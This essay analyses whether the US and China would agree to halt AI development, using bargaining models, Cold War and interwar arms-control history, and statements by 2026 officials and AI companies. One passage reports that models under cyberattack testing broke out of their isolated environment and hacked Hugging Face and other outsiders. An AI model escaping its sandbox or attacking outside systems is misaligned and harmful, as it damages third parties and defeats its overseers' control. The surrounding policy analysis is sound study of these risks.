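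When w is 1, China accepts the freeze if it thinks the US has more than about a 63% chance of winning. When w is 2, the threshold falls to about 56%. The more fearful China is, the less pessimistic it has to be to sign, but the threshold never falls below 50%.

The cost of a freeze depends heavily on what it covers. The Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* quotes the campaign group PauseAI, which expects China to want a treaty if it binds other countries and is adequately enforced. The post adds that China might do better than the United States under a ban on building AI. If the ban did not cover chip development, China could keep working to match American chips and be in a stronger position when the ban ended. If this brought the cost of a freeze below 0.17, even the government in the first row would sign.

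The post suggests that a fair treaty might have to restrict Chinese chip development or compensate the United States. Restricting chips would make the freeze more attractive to Washington but less so to Beijing, because China would lose its best means of catching up later.

### Why an American offer might look like a trap

China might also doubt that a freeze would stop the United States. American companies have unreleased models, so a freeze at the level of the best public models could leave the United States further ahead than China can see. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models a similar problem among competing AI firms, whose internal progress becomes visible only after a delay. The United States could also continue development in secret, or be the first to resume when the agreement ended.

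Suppose the United States is certain to win if it cheats, and a Chinese government that believes the winner will dominate values that outcome at −1.04. If that government thinks the United States has an 80% chance of winning an open race, it should sign if it puts the chance of American cheating below about 46%. If it gives the United States only a 65% chance of winning, it should sign only if it puts the chance of cheating below about 6%. The more likely a state is to lose an open race, the less proof it needs that its rival will comply.

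A US offer to freeze AI development might itself make China more suspicious. Suppose Beijing initially thinks the United States is equally likely to be honest or planning to cheat. An honest United States could probably win the race, so Beijing expects it to propose a freeze only 30% of the time. It expects a United States planning to cheat to propose one 90% of the time. When the proposal arrives, Beijing should raise its estimate that the United States is planning to cheat from 50% to 75%. It would then refuse a freeze that it would have accepted if it had trusted the United States a little more.

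American officials could not remove this suspicion just by saying they were sincere. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), explains that a statement carries no information if an insincere government would also gain by making it. In July 1914, Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate an attack on Serbia. The German foreign secretary expected "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warnings had little effect. To be believed, a government has to do something that an insincere one would be unwilling to do, such as stopping its own largest training runs first and letting foreigners verify that they have stopped.

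In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that such checks are difficult for AI, which falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian AI are so similar and closely connected that inspectors would need access to a state's military and economic secrets. A trailing state might reasonably worry that the leader would use those secrets to stay ahead.

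### Promises a stronger state cannot make

The United States might instead ask China to let it win in return for a promise of good treatment, as Aschenbrenner proposes. But China would have to trust the United States to keep that promise after the United States no longer had any reason to fear China. Fearon calls this a commitment problem: a state cannot bind itself not to exploit a future advantage.

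A simplified example shows how this can lead to war even when both sides know everything about each other. Two states share something worth 1 a year. Each has an even chance of winning a war, which would destroy a fifth of the value. Each can therefore expect 0.4 a year from fighting (0.5 × 0.8), so both prefer an equal split, which gives each 0.5.

Suppose that from next year, one state's chance of winning a war will be 90%. It could then expect 0.72 a year from fighting (0.9 × 0.8), so it would demand at least that much in any peaceful settlement, leaving its rival at most 0.28. The rising state could promise today to keep the equal split, but nothing would force it to keep that promise once it was stronger. If the rival cares enough about the future, it does better to fight now for 0.4 a year.

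Fearon stresses that the weakening state in this example fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it does not fear an attack. In 1914, Austria and Germany worried that a stronger Russia would pursue a more aggressive policy in the Balkans. Russia could have promised restraint, but Austria could not have enforced the promise after Russia had grown stronger.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that several causes of war share this mechanism. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts so far and so fast that the shift outweighs what both sides would save by avoiding a fight. For states that care a great deal about the future, the condition in the example is:

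change in the chance of winning × share that survives a war > share that a war destroys

In the example, 0.4 × 0.8 is 0.32, which is more than 0.2, so the states fight. If a war would destroy half of what they were fighting over, no change in power could satisfy the condition. Nuclear weapons therefore make a deliberate Chinese war much harder to justify, as long as they still work as a deterrent. Sabotage that destroyed much less could be worthwhile after a smaller shift.

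*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and concludes that the commitment problem creates a significant risk of war before one state finishes building it. A halt could reduce that risk by preventing the shift in power. China would then not have to rely on a promise about how the United States would use its new strength, which is the best reason for a frightened trailing state to prefer a halt to any American offer of shared benefits. Fearon notes that a rising state can also benefit from limiting its own growth, because this removes its rival's reason to attack.

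*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how a state could reassure its rivals through narrower commitments, such as respecting their sovereignty. It suggests that these commitments might be stronger in an agreement between several countries than if one state made them alone. Such an agreement may help while the other countries can still punish a violation, but it would not help much against a state that already had a decisive strategic advantage.

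The terms of a halt can create a commitment problem too. Powell discusses disputes over territory such as the Golan Heights, where holding the land makes a state stronger in the next dispute. States can often settle such disputes through small concessions, but a concession that causes a large enough jump in power can lead to war. If a treaty required China to give up its most advanced chip factories, China would be weaker in every later negotiation about the treaty, so it might refuse even if it considered the other terms fair.

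### Keeping the agreement

The fear that leads China to sign a freeze also gives it more to gain by cheating. If a country racing alone always wins, as the earlier calculation assumed, and q is 1%, then secretly breaking the freeze is worth 0.15 to China when w is 0.2 and 0.94 when w is 1. Keeping the freeze is worth −0.3, so successful cheating gains China about 0.45 in the first case and 1.24 in the second.

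*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives another reason to expect cheating. The country that develops more capable AI gets most of the benefits but shares the risk of catastrophe with everyone else. China might also cheat because it expected the United States, which would face the same temptation, to cheat.

Repeated dealings often keep rivals honest, because each can punish the other later. Fearon uses the example of two gunslingers to explain why this can fail. Both would rather live in peace than duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. A dead gunslinger cannot retaliate, so the prospect of meeting again protects neither of them. The more permanent a state thinks dominance would be, the less it can rely on punishing a cheat afterwards, and the more it needs to catch the cheat in time.

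But fear of dominance can also make detection a stronger deterrent. Suppose that if inspectors catch China cheating before it wins, both countries go back to racing. A Chinese government that believes the winner will dominate, and that the United States has an 80% chance of winning an open race, would value a return to racing at −0.64. It would keep the freeze if inspectors had at least a 78% chance of catching it in time. If it put the American chance at 65%, it would fear a new race less, and inspectors would need a 96% chance. The danger of cheating is therefore greatest when China thinks it has nearly caught up.

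In a patent-race experiment by Silipo, which Kassab and Xie describe, players were more likely to cooperate when they started level than when one started ahead, but those who started level stopped cooperating as they approached the finish. This is a reason for the two governments to agree on inspections before superintelligence seems close.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that agreements based on verification may be more stable than they look. According to the paper, either country could suddenly abandon one but would find it hard to build a large lead by doing so. The smaller that lead, the less a country gains by leaving first.

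How long such an agreement remains stable depends partly on computing power. In the example in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower that starts six months behind gets about 81% of its initial progress from the leader's work, and needs 12 months to catch up if the leader stops. But both countries keep adding computing power during the halt, so a secret programme could move faster the longer the halt lasts. After two years, the follower would need less than six months to catch up.

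The study estimates that cooperation in this example can last about 19 months. After that, the burden of the inspections needed to deter cheating would outweigh the agreement's value to one of the countries. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader from the start, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Letting China keep developing chips would therefore make a freeze easier for it to sign but would also make cheating faster and harder to stop.

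## What did leading and trailing states do in earlier arms races?

In the calculations above, a leader refuses a halt if it is confident enough of winning, and a trailing state accepts an unequal halt only if it expects to lose. Governments faced similar choices several times in the twentieth century. The Soviet Union trailed the United States in three well-documented cases, and Japan trailed the United States and Britain in a fourth.

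### The atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

For four years after the Second World War, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. American officials disagreed about how long this would last. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran wartime science policy, advised in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. General Leslie Groves, who led the Manhattan Project that built the bomb, usually estimated 20 years.

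Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, attribute Groves's confidence that the Soviet Union would not soon build a bomb partly to his secret effort to buy up the world's uranium. In December 1945 he claimed that the trust he used for this controlled 97% of output. Because the effort was secret, few people could question his estimate. He also thought Soviet industry was far too primitive to build a bomb. Yet Zaidi and Dafoe cite Carl Shulman's calculation that Soviet national income in 1946 was about 14 times the total cost of the Manhattan Project.

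Some officials called the bomb "the winning weapon" and expected it to give them power in negotiations. They also wanted it to deter a Soviet invasion of Europe, since most of the American army was going home. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, shared these hopes until he found that the bomb wasn't helping him in talks with the Soviets. He then adopted a plan by Bush for the United States to eventually give up its bombs.

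Bush, who expected a short lead, wanted to trade it away, while Groves, who expected a long one, wanted either an enforceable ban or American supremacy. This is consistent with the idea that belief in a lasting lead makes a leader reluctant to stop. But Groves's policy preference may also have influenced his estimate, because a long lead supported the policy he wanted.

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier appointed by President Truman, presented the official American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic work. The Soviet Union would first have to open its resources to a survey, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs only at the end. Zaidi and Dafoe call this sequence a hidden American veto, because the United States could learn Soviet secrets early and then abandon the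 process, having given up little. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviets had only two cards, their scientific progress and their uranium, and that the plan made them show both at once.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Every country would first renounce atomic weapons and destroy its stocks within three months. Governments would only then consider how to make sure that everyone complied, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. The United States would have lost its monopoly before any inspections began.

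Stalin probably wanted neither plan. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his, Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables in which he responded to American criticism in November 1946 by approving the addition of permanent inspections to the Soviet proposal, while the bomb programme continued. A Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) adds that Stalin would not accept a plan that might put the Soviet Union at a disadvantage, even briefly.

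Baruch's team did not try very hard to change Stalin's mind. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, historians largely conclude that the team thought the plan was the most the United States could safely offer. The team preferred no agreement to a weaker one because it expected the United States to dominate in atomic weapons for decades anyway. The plan was effectively dead by early 1947, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

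The United States also did little with its four-year monopoly on atomic bombs, and failed to turn it into lasting dominance. Several generals wanted to use force to stop the Soviet programme, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, wanted the United States to threaten war. But the country had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and knew little about where to aim them, and its public was tired of war. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that overconfidence also discouraged an attack, since officials who expected a long lead saw less need to hurry.

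### Multiple warheads, 1968 to 1974

By the late 1960s the Soviet Union had nearly as many long-range missiles as the United States. American engineers then found a way to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target. These missiles, known as MIRVs, made a surprise attack more tempting. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles and needs one warhead to destroy each enemy missile. An attacker with single-warhead missiles has to fire all 1,000 to destroy the other side's, but with three warheads on each missile it has to fire only about a third of them.

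The United States began testing MIRVs in August 1968. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) uses declassified American records to show that President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger hoped for a technological advantage to replace the numerical one they could not restore. Nixon missed the days of the Cuban missile crisis, when, as he recalled, the United States had ten times as many weapons as the Soviet Union. In 1971 he told his military chiefs, "We are not gonna freeze ourselves."

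Gerard Smith, who ran the government's arms control agency, had proposed that in 1969. Under his plan, called Stop Where We Are, both countries would build no more missile launchers and would ban both MIRVs and missile defences. The plan had to take effect before either country finished testing MIRVs, because satellites and radar could detect test flights, but nobody could tell from a distance how many warheads a missile carried. The United States had carried out seven tests of its land-based MIRVs by June 1969 and finished testing in the summer of 1970.

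Smith's agency also warned that the American lead would not last. It predicted that by 1978 the Soviet Union could put eight warheads on each of its largest missiles, so that 400 of them could send 3,200 warheads against America's 1,054 land-based missiles. Nixon nevertheless forbade Smith to propose the plan to the Soviets.

Congress wanted a ban on MIRVs, so in April 1970 the White House offered one that it expected Moscow to reject. Under the proposal, neither side could test or deploy MIRVs, but both could produce them, and inspectors would visit missile sites. The United States, with its tests nearly complete, could have stockpiled a working weapon that the Soviet Union could not develop without tests. The Soviets replied with a ban on production and deployment that had no on-site inspections and allowed testing, which would have let them learn what the Americans already knew.

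SALT I, which Nixon signed in May 1972, limited missile launchers but not warheads. It allowed the Soviet Union more launchers than the United States, but the White House counted about 5,900 American warheads and 3,700 Soviet ones. Kissinger told senators that the United States would keep this lead for the agreement's five years even if the Soviets deployed missiles with several independently targeted warheads (MIRVs). The Soviets began testing MIRVs in 1973, began deploying them in 1974, and were soon adding about 500 warheads a year.

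By then Kissinger was trying to limit the weapon he had protected. In May 1973 he asked the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev to stop testing MIRVs on land-based missiles, which would have left only the United States with them. Brezhnev refused. Kissinger privately described the American position as "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward". In November 1974 the two sides provisionally agreed that each could have up to 1,320 missiles with multiple warheads.

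Kieninger calls Nixon's decision a mistake but acknowledges that nobody knows whether the Soviet Union would have accepted Smith's plan. The Soviets had rejected an American offer of a freeze in 1964 because they were behind, and later wanted to reach parity before negotiating. At the first talks in 1969, their delegates did not bring up MIRVs.

The two countries did agree in 1972 to limit missile defences to two sites each. The Soviets wanted to avoid an expensive race in defences and repeatedly pressed for a separate agreement on them. Nixon and Kissinger accepted limits but resisted a complete ban, partly because it would have weakened the main justification for MIRVs, which was that they could overwhelm Soviet defences.

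### The Strategic Defense Initiative and Reykjavik, 1983 to 1986

In March 1983 President Reagan announced a research programme to defend the United States against nuclear missiles, later called the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). A working shield might have let the United States attack first and then stop the few Soviet missiles that survived. No such shield existed, so the leader's advantage was only a possibility.

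Reagan presented SDI as protection rather than a route to dominance. At his October 1986 summit with Mikhail Gorbachev in Reykjavik, he compared it to keeping gas masks after a ban on chemical weapons, and offered to share the technology. The State Department's *Editorial Note* quotes White House talking points, written just after the summit, that call SDI "our best hope of a safer world".

*The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006), which published both governments' records, shows that Gorbachev proposed halving both countries' strategic weapons and removing all their medium-range missiles from Europe if the United States kept SDI in the laboratory for at least ten years. He and Reagan also came close to agreeing to abolish nuclear weapons altogether, on the same condition.

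Reagan refused. In his diary, quoted in Klein's account of the summit, he wrote, "The price was high but I wouldn't sell." He also believed that Congress would not fund a programme confined to laboratories, according to the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media.

Gorbachev did not believe the United States would share SDI, its planned missile defence, since it would not even share milking machines. His adviser Georgy Arbatov told the Americans that their proposal required "an exceptional level of trust". The Soviets would have had to give up missiles while the United States continued to test a defence against them. This was a commitment problem, because nothing would have forced the United States to share the defence once it had built it.

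Gorbachev's scientists had told him that the shield would probably not work, and that even if it did, the Soviet Union could defeat it easily and cheaply with decoys and multiple warheads. He pressed for limits anyway, partly because tests in space might lead to weapons that could attack the Soviet Union from orbit. Savranskaya and Blanton add that Soviet leaders still remembered Hitler's surprise attack. A trailing state can therefore fear a breakthrough enough to seek a halt even when its own experts doubt it will happen.

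The same fear also led the Soviet Union to build more. In the mid-1980s it started several projects to develop missiles that could get through a shield, as the nuclear weapons analyst Pavel Podvig (2013) explains. Because it could respond to SDI in this way, it did not need a halt so badly that it would accept any terms. Eighteen days after the summit, the Soviet leadership discussed allowing SDI tests in the air and at sites on the ground, but not in space. But a scandal over secret arms sales to Iran was about to weaken Reagan, and the chance of a deal passed.

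The United States never built the full missile shield planned under the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Gerold Yonas, the programme's first chief scientist, still thinks SDI helped to end the Cold War, according to the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*. Soviet documents give that view little support. Podvig, in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, concludes from them that SDI caused serious concern in Moscow but was not decisive in advancing arms control.

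### The Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 to 1936

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, by contrast, the leading states accepted a halt and the trailing state agreed to stay behind. The treaty limited the United States and Britain to 525,000 tons each of battleships and other large warships, and Japan to 315,000 tons, or 60% as much. The countries also scrapped ships under construction and stopped building new ones for a time.

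Japan's navy had wanted a fleet 70% as large as the US Navy's. It expected any war with the United States to take place in the western Pacific, close to its own ports, and calculated that it could win there at that ratio. According to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, the US Navy had concluded much the same, which is why the American delegation asked for a 40% margin. The difference between 60% and 70% was 52,500 tons, or one and a half ships of the largest size the treaty allowed.

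Kato Tomosaburo, Japan's navy minister and chief delegate, accepted the lower figure over the protests of his own officers. He argued that Japan needed good relations with the United States and could not afford a naval race. In return, he obtained a ban on new fortifications on many Pacific islands, including Guam and the Philippines, so American ships would have no strong bases near Japan. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* argues that this left Japan dominant in the western Pacific despite its smaller fleet. Japan therefore gave up less than the unequal ratio suggests.

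Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, accepted the treaty's ban because he thought Congress would refuse to pay for the bases anyway. His reasoning supports the more sceptical view, argued by Costlow (2022) in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, that arms control usually confirms decisions governments have already made. If so, the United States gave up little that it would have built.

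The limits on large ships left countries free to compete in cruisers, destroyers and submarines, much as SALT I later left them free to compete in warheads. Many Japanese naval officers never accepted the 60% ratio, and in January 1936 Japan walked out of talks on extending the limits. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, American and British leaders were not alarmed, because they were sure they would win a race. The *Los Angeles Times* wrote, "So now for a naval race!" Japan attacked Pearl Harbor less than six years after the walkout.

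### Did belief and fear decide the outcomes?

| Case | Did belief in a lasting lead make the leader refuse? | Did fear make the trailing state seek a halt or race? |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic monopoly | Partly: it offered a halt, but on terms that protected its lead until the end | It raced, while proposing that the leader disarm first |
| Multiple warheads | Yes, though it may not have had a deal to refuse | It raced to catch up |
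| Strategic Defense Initiative | It refused, but Reagan wanted protection more than dominance | Both: it offered large concessions and developed new missiles |
| Large warships | No: it accepted a fixed margin | It accepted second place, then left |

MIRVs are the clearest case of a leading state refusing a halt because it believed in its lead. Nixon and Kissinger wanted an advantage, thought it would last, and blocked a proposal that would have ended it. But they did not expect it to give them permanent control over the Soviet Union, so they held only a mild version of the belief in decisive strategic advantage. American beliefs during the atomic monopoly came closer to the full version, yet the United States also made the most ambitious offer of any leading state in these races. The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had both impressed and frightened American officials and voters.

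The trailing states' behaviour depended heavily on whether they thought they could catch up. Stalin believed he could, and the Soviet leaders who turned down the 1964 freeze were already building missiles quickly. Kato thought Japan could not afford a race. These cases fit the earlier calculation, but Japan's walkout in 1936 fits less well because its rivals were confident of outbuilding it. Japanese leaders may have judged their chances differently.

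Stalin may have wanted a bomb simply because great powers would have them, rather than out of fear. Zaidi and Dafoe report that he did not seem to fear either the bomb's destructive power or an arms race.

Verification problems are a strong rival explanation for the failure of the Baruch Plan. Inspectors who could reassure Washington that there was no secret Soviet bomb programme would also have shown it where to attack, and Stalin opposed foreign inspections in any case. Zaidi and Dafoe think there were so many obstacles that better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan. Battleships were easier to control because they took years to build and were hard to hide. But verification problems do not explain Nixon's refusal to ban MIRVs. Kissinger's scientific advisers and a presidential committee thought American intelligence could monitor a ban without on-site inspections, although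 the military disagreed.

Governments agreed to the Washington treaty and to limits on missile defences in large part because they were reluctant to pay for the weapons they gave up. This is discouraging for a halt on AI, since many companies expect AI to make them money.

Domestic politics mattered in every case. Truman chose Baruch largely because Congress would accept him, and Baruch changed an earlier State Department plan partly because he refused to be a "messenger boy". *Negotiating from Weakness, 1969–1975* argues that Nixon and Kissinger wanted an arms agreement before the 1972 election campaign and did not care about its details. That may be true of most of SALT I, but it is hard to believe of MIRVs, because Nixon told Kissinger in October 1969 that they were the one issue on which "we really want to hold the line".

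### How far the comparison goes

Four cases cannot show how often belief in a lasting lead prevents a halt, especially since three involve the same two countries. Zaidi and Dafoe treat the Baruch Plan as a single case whose outcome one large shock could have changed, so they rely more on how officials reasoned than on the outcome. Historians also know much more about the American side. Physics Today's *The Strategic Offense Initiative* criticizes most writing on SDI for the same imbalance.

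Hindsight affects the choice of cases too. People remember these negotiations partly because the rivals stayed strong enough to keep negotiating or to fight. A lead that quickly became permanent dominance would have left nobody to bargain with, so famous arms talks will mostly involve leads that faded. Although the Soviet bomb and Soviet MIRVs show that leaders can badly overestimate their lead, they do not show that every lead fades.

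AI also differs from these weapons in ways that could make a lead more valuable. Zaidi and Dafoe note that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country has a second-strike force, but they see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being useful. The Soviet Union took four years to match the first American atomic test and about five to match the first MIRV test. With recursive self-improvement, a rival in AI might not have years to catch up.

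The older weapons also carried no risk of loss of control, so Truman, Nixon and Reagan never had to consider one of the strongest reasons for a leader to halt AI development.

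## Do Washington and Beijing hold the belief, and does it explain what they do?

By the time Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, he and President Trump had both rejected calls from the American technology industry to slow AI development, according to the Al Jazeera report *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026). Belief in a decisive strategic advantage would explain both refusals, but so would ordinary rivalry, worry about markets, doubt that AI is dangerous, or distrust of the other side. A verified halt would address some of these objections but not others.

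### What American officials have said

Distrust of China is the reason American officials give most plainly for not pausing AI. In a May 2025 interview, the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked Vice President JD Vance whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on and leave Americans enslaved to Chinese-run AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more definite on 8 September 2026: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) quotes his remark in the Center for American Progress' proposal for talks between the two countries.

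Vance's talk of enslavement suggests he thinks defeat could be permanent, though he was describing a Chinese victory, not an American one. Bessent's remark makes sense however long the winner's power would last. Both men objected to a pause that China might not join, and neither gave a reason to refuse one that China could be shown to be keeping. The Center for American Progress sees some hope that Chinese cooperation would change Bessent's answer, but acknowledges that it might not.

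In *How China Thinks About AI*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) writes that he constantly hears people argue that America must slow down before it builds something it can't control, but that it can't slow down unless China does, and China won't, so America can't. These people often begin by admitting that they are not China experts.

Trump's reason is different. His administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 described a race for "global dominance", but the prize was fairly ordinary. The country with the largest AI industry would set the world's technical standards and gain economic and military benefits. The plan compared this to the space race, and the Soviet Union remained a superpower for another two decades after losing it. At an event that week, Trump said "America is going to win it" (Axios, *AI's global race in the dark*, 2025).

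On 24 September 2026, the day of his talks with Xi, Trump wrote that "Super Intelligence" would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", according to Business Standard's *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026). He had announced that week that US government documents would call artificial intelligence "super intelligence". When he or his officials use the term, they may mean a chatbot, so their use of it is poor evidence that they expect AI to far exceed human ability.

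Two days later he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was "leading China by a lot", and added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, Al Jazeera, 2026). These remarks are the closest any senior American official has come to expressing the reasoning behind the deadlock described earlier, in which a player who is ahead turns down a draw. Better inspections would not change the mind of someone who reasons this way.

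But Trump did not say that the lead would grow, or that it would last without further effort. He also compared warnings about AI to other supposed "hoaxes", including climate change. A leader who thinks the danger is imaginary has no reason to give up even a small advantage.

He may also overestimate the advantage. When he made the same claim in January 2026, the fact-checking site PolitiFact rated it half true. *Trump says the U.S. leads China ‘by a lot’ in AI* (Tuquero, 2026) cites experts who put Chinese models only a few months behind but considered the American lead in chips commanding. In the earlier calculation, overestimating the chance of winning makes a verified halt less attractive, whatever the prize is worth.

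David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI throughout this period, has rejected the belief. In August 2025 he wrote on X that the "doomer narratives" were wrong to predict that the leading model would improve itself and leave the others "in the dust", because the best models were clustering together instead. He still opposes a slowdown. Axios reports in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that he dismissed Dario Amodei's November plan for one as "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to keep out competitors. That objection is about markets, and Sacks may have changed his mind about self-improvement since 2025, but his position shows that an official can reject both the belief and the slowdown.

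Quite different opinions can lead to the same refusal under the simple calculation. In the figures below, the United States has an 80% chance of winning, and a mutual halt is again valued at 0. The opinions are illustrations, not estimates of what any official thinks.

| Opinion | Value of winning (w) | Chance of catastrophe | Value of racing | Response to a halt that is sure to hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
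| The winner will dominate, and the risk is modest | 1 | 5% | +0.32 | refuses |
| A close second does nearly as well, and the danger is mostly a hoax | 0.2 | 1% | +0.07 | refuses |
| A close second does nearly as well, and the danger is real | 0.2 | 5% | −0.14 | accepts |
| The winner will dominate, and the danger is serious | 1 | 15% | −0.24 | accepts |

Trump's public remarks fit the hoax row at least as well as the row above it. Bessent's remarks fit an official who takes the danger seriously but expects China to cheat. With w at 0.2 and a 5% risk, that official would race, because racing is worth −0.14 and halting while China races is worth −0.44. If China could prove it had stopped, the official would prefer that both countries halt.

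People outside the administration have made the stronger claim. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) warned that a decisive Chinese advantage in AI would make America's economic and military dominance "evaporate". Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, told a congressional committee in June 2025 that the United States was in a race towards superintelligence, but he described it as a race of "humanity against time and our own creation" (Beall, 2025). He thought any country that built superintelligence under present conditions could cause an existential crisis, although a hostile country doing so would be worse. So even people who tell Congress about a race to superintelligence don't always believe the winner will be safe.

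### Does American policy fit the belief?

A government convinced that a small lead would become permanent would probably not sell its rival the chips needed to catch up. Trump decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, a decision that Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, called "nuts".

An article for Brookings, a research organisation, defended the sales, arguing that AI progress had levelled off and superintelligence was not close, so cutting American companies out of the world's largest chip market would do more harm than good. Progress in 2026 has outpaced that forecast, but the defence shows the assumption behind the policy, or at least the one its supporters needed. If an intelligence explosion were a year or two away, each shipment would increase the number of automated AI researchers China could run during it.

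The November 2026 restrictions on Chinese companies' use of chips abroad are closer to what a government that held the belief would want. But a government would also impose them if it were annoyed about copying or wanted more bargaining power over trade.

Washington has restrained its own companies too. According to the Center for American Progress, the administration built what amounts to a secret licensing system during 2026. It used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks, and got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. Chinese open models are exempt, so they face looser rules in the United States than American models do.

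These rules limit who can use a finished model but barely address how fast a company may build the next one. A believer could welcome them because a model that stays inside the company is harder for China to copy, but so could someone who worried only about criminals using AI to hack hospitals.

An op-ed in The Western Journal goes further and argues that neither the White House nor China's Politburo really believes in superintelligence. For the White House, the chip sales and Sacks's remarks make this plausible. It is harder to reconcile with Trump's November 2026 remark that "It may be too super," quoted in *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). That sounds like unease about the technology itself, but it is weak evidence because it was a single joke and Trump habitually calls all AI "super intelligence".

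### Why the companies began asking for a slowdown

Amodei gave the clearest statement of the belief from an American company. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he argued that if China could not get millions of chips, the United States and its allies might for a while be the only ones with AI that outperformed nearly all people at nearly everything. Because such AI could help build even better AI, he wrote, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". He offered this as a possibility and used it to argue for chip controls.

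In September 2026 the same man called for the leading companies to slow down. Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* describes the proposal as "pacing the frontier", or deliberately slowing improvement in the best models. Within a day, the heads of the other three top American developers had agreed with him: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI.

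In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks when some of them broke out of their isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that internal models had hacked outsiders. Both paused training, then largely resumed after strengthening their safeguards, according to the Center for American Progress. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international efforts to pace automated AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. In early September, Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, echoed him.

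In November, Amodei detailed his proposal for a slower pace. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put independent evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause. The executives who supported him in September endorsed a slower pace, which does not commit them to these rules.

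Nothing in the plan suggests that Amodei has stopped believing in a durable advantage. He may instead have come to think AI was more dangerous. His proposals in 2025 and 2026 rest on the same forecast, that AI will improve itself, and someone who expects this has reason both to want to be first and to fear what happens next.

His stated estimate of the danger hasn't obviously risen either. In 2023 he already put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong at 10 to 25%. In the simple calculation, a believer with an 80% chance of winning prefers a verified halt once the risk passes 10.7%, so most of that range would have favoured a halt three years before he asked for anything like one. Instead, the danger seems to have come closer and become easier to show to other people. By the time he asked, models had escaped from a test, and companies were using AI to build its own successors.

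The slowdown would also be easier for a believer to accept than a halt. A wait of 60 to 90 days would use up between a third and a half of a six-month lead. If China kept going at full speed, two or three such waits would use up the whole lead, unless a slower American frontier also gave Chinese companies less to copy. The companies therefore want the waiting to be mutual. Anthropic has asked for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism", and Martin thinks each company sees a prisoner's dilemma in which it won't slow down without assurance that its rivals will too.

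Sacks's suspicion that the companies are protecting their own position is reasonable, since testing rules cost a small competitor more than they cost Anthropic. But slowing down would also be expensive for the companies. AI shares fell after the September call. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of more than a trillion dollars, and Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale. If the delay is genuine, it is better evidence of his beliefs than the call, because he gives something up by delaying.

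### The official Chinese position

Xi set out the government's line on 17 July 2026 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, comparing AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. Qiushi's *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026), a commentary on the speech for the website of the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, explained that "stability without speed is stagnation" and speed without stability is reckless. The risks it named were mostly familiar, such as biased algorithms, information bubbles and the misuse of data, and its remedy was better rules alongside faster development.

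The Hugging Face attack happened the same month and gave party writers a more alarming subject. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, an essay for the same website about who should take the blame if AI gets out of control, Zhong (2026) opened by saying that what humanity had long feared had finally happened. Zhong explained Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that turns the planet into paperclips, and quoted the physics laureate Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI escapes human control completely. Zhong also quoted Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic, but concluded that more and more people see loss of control as a real risk.

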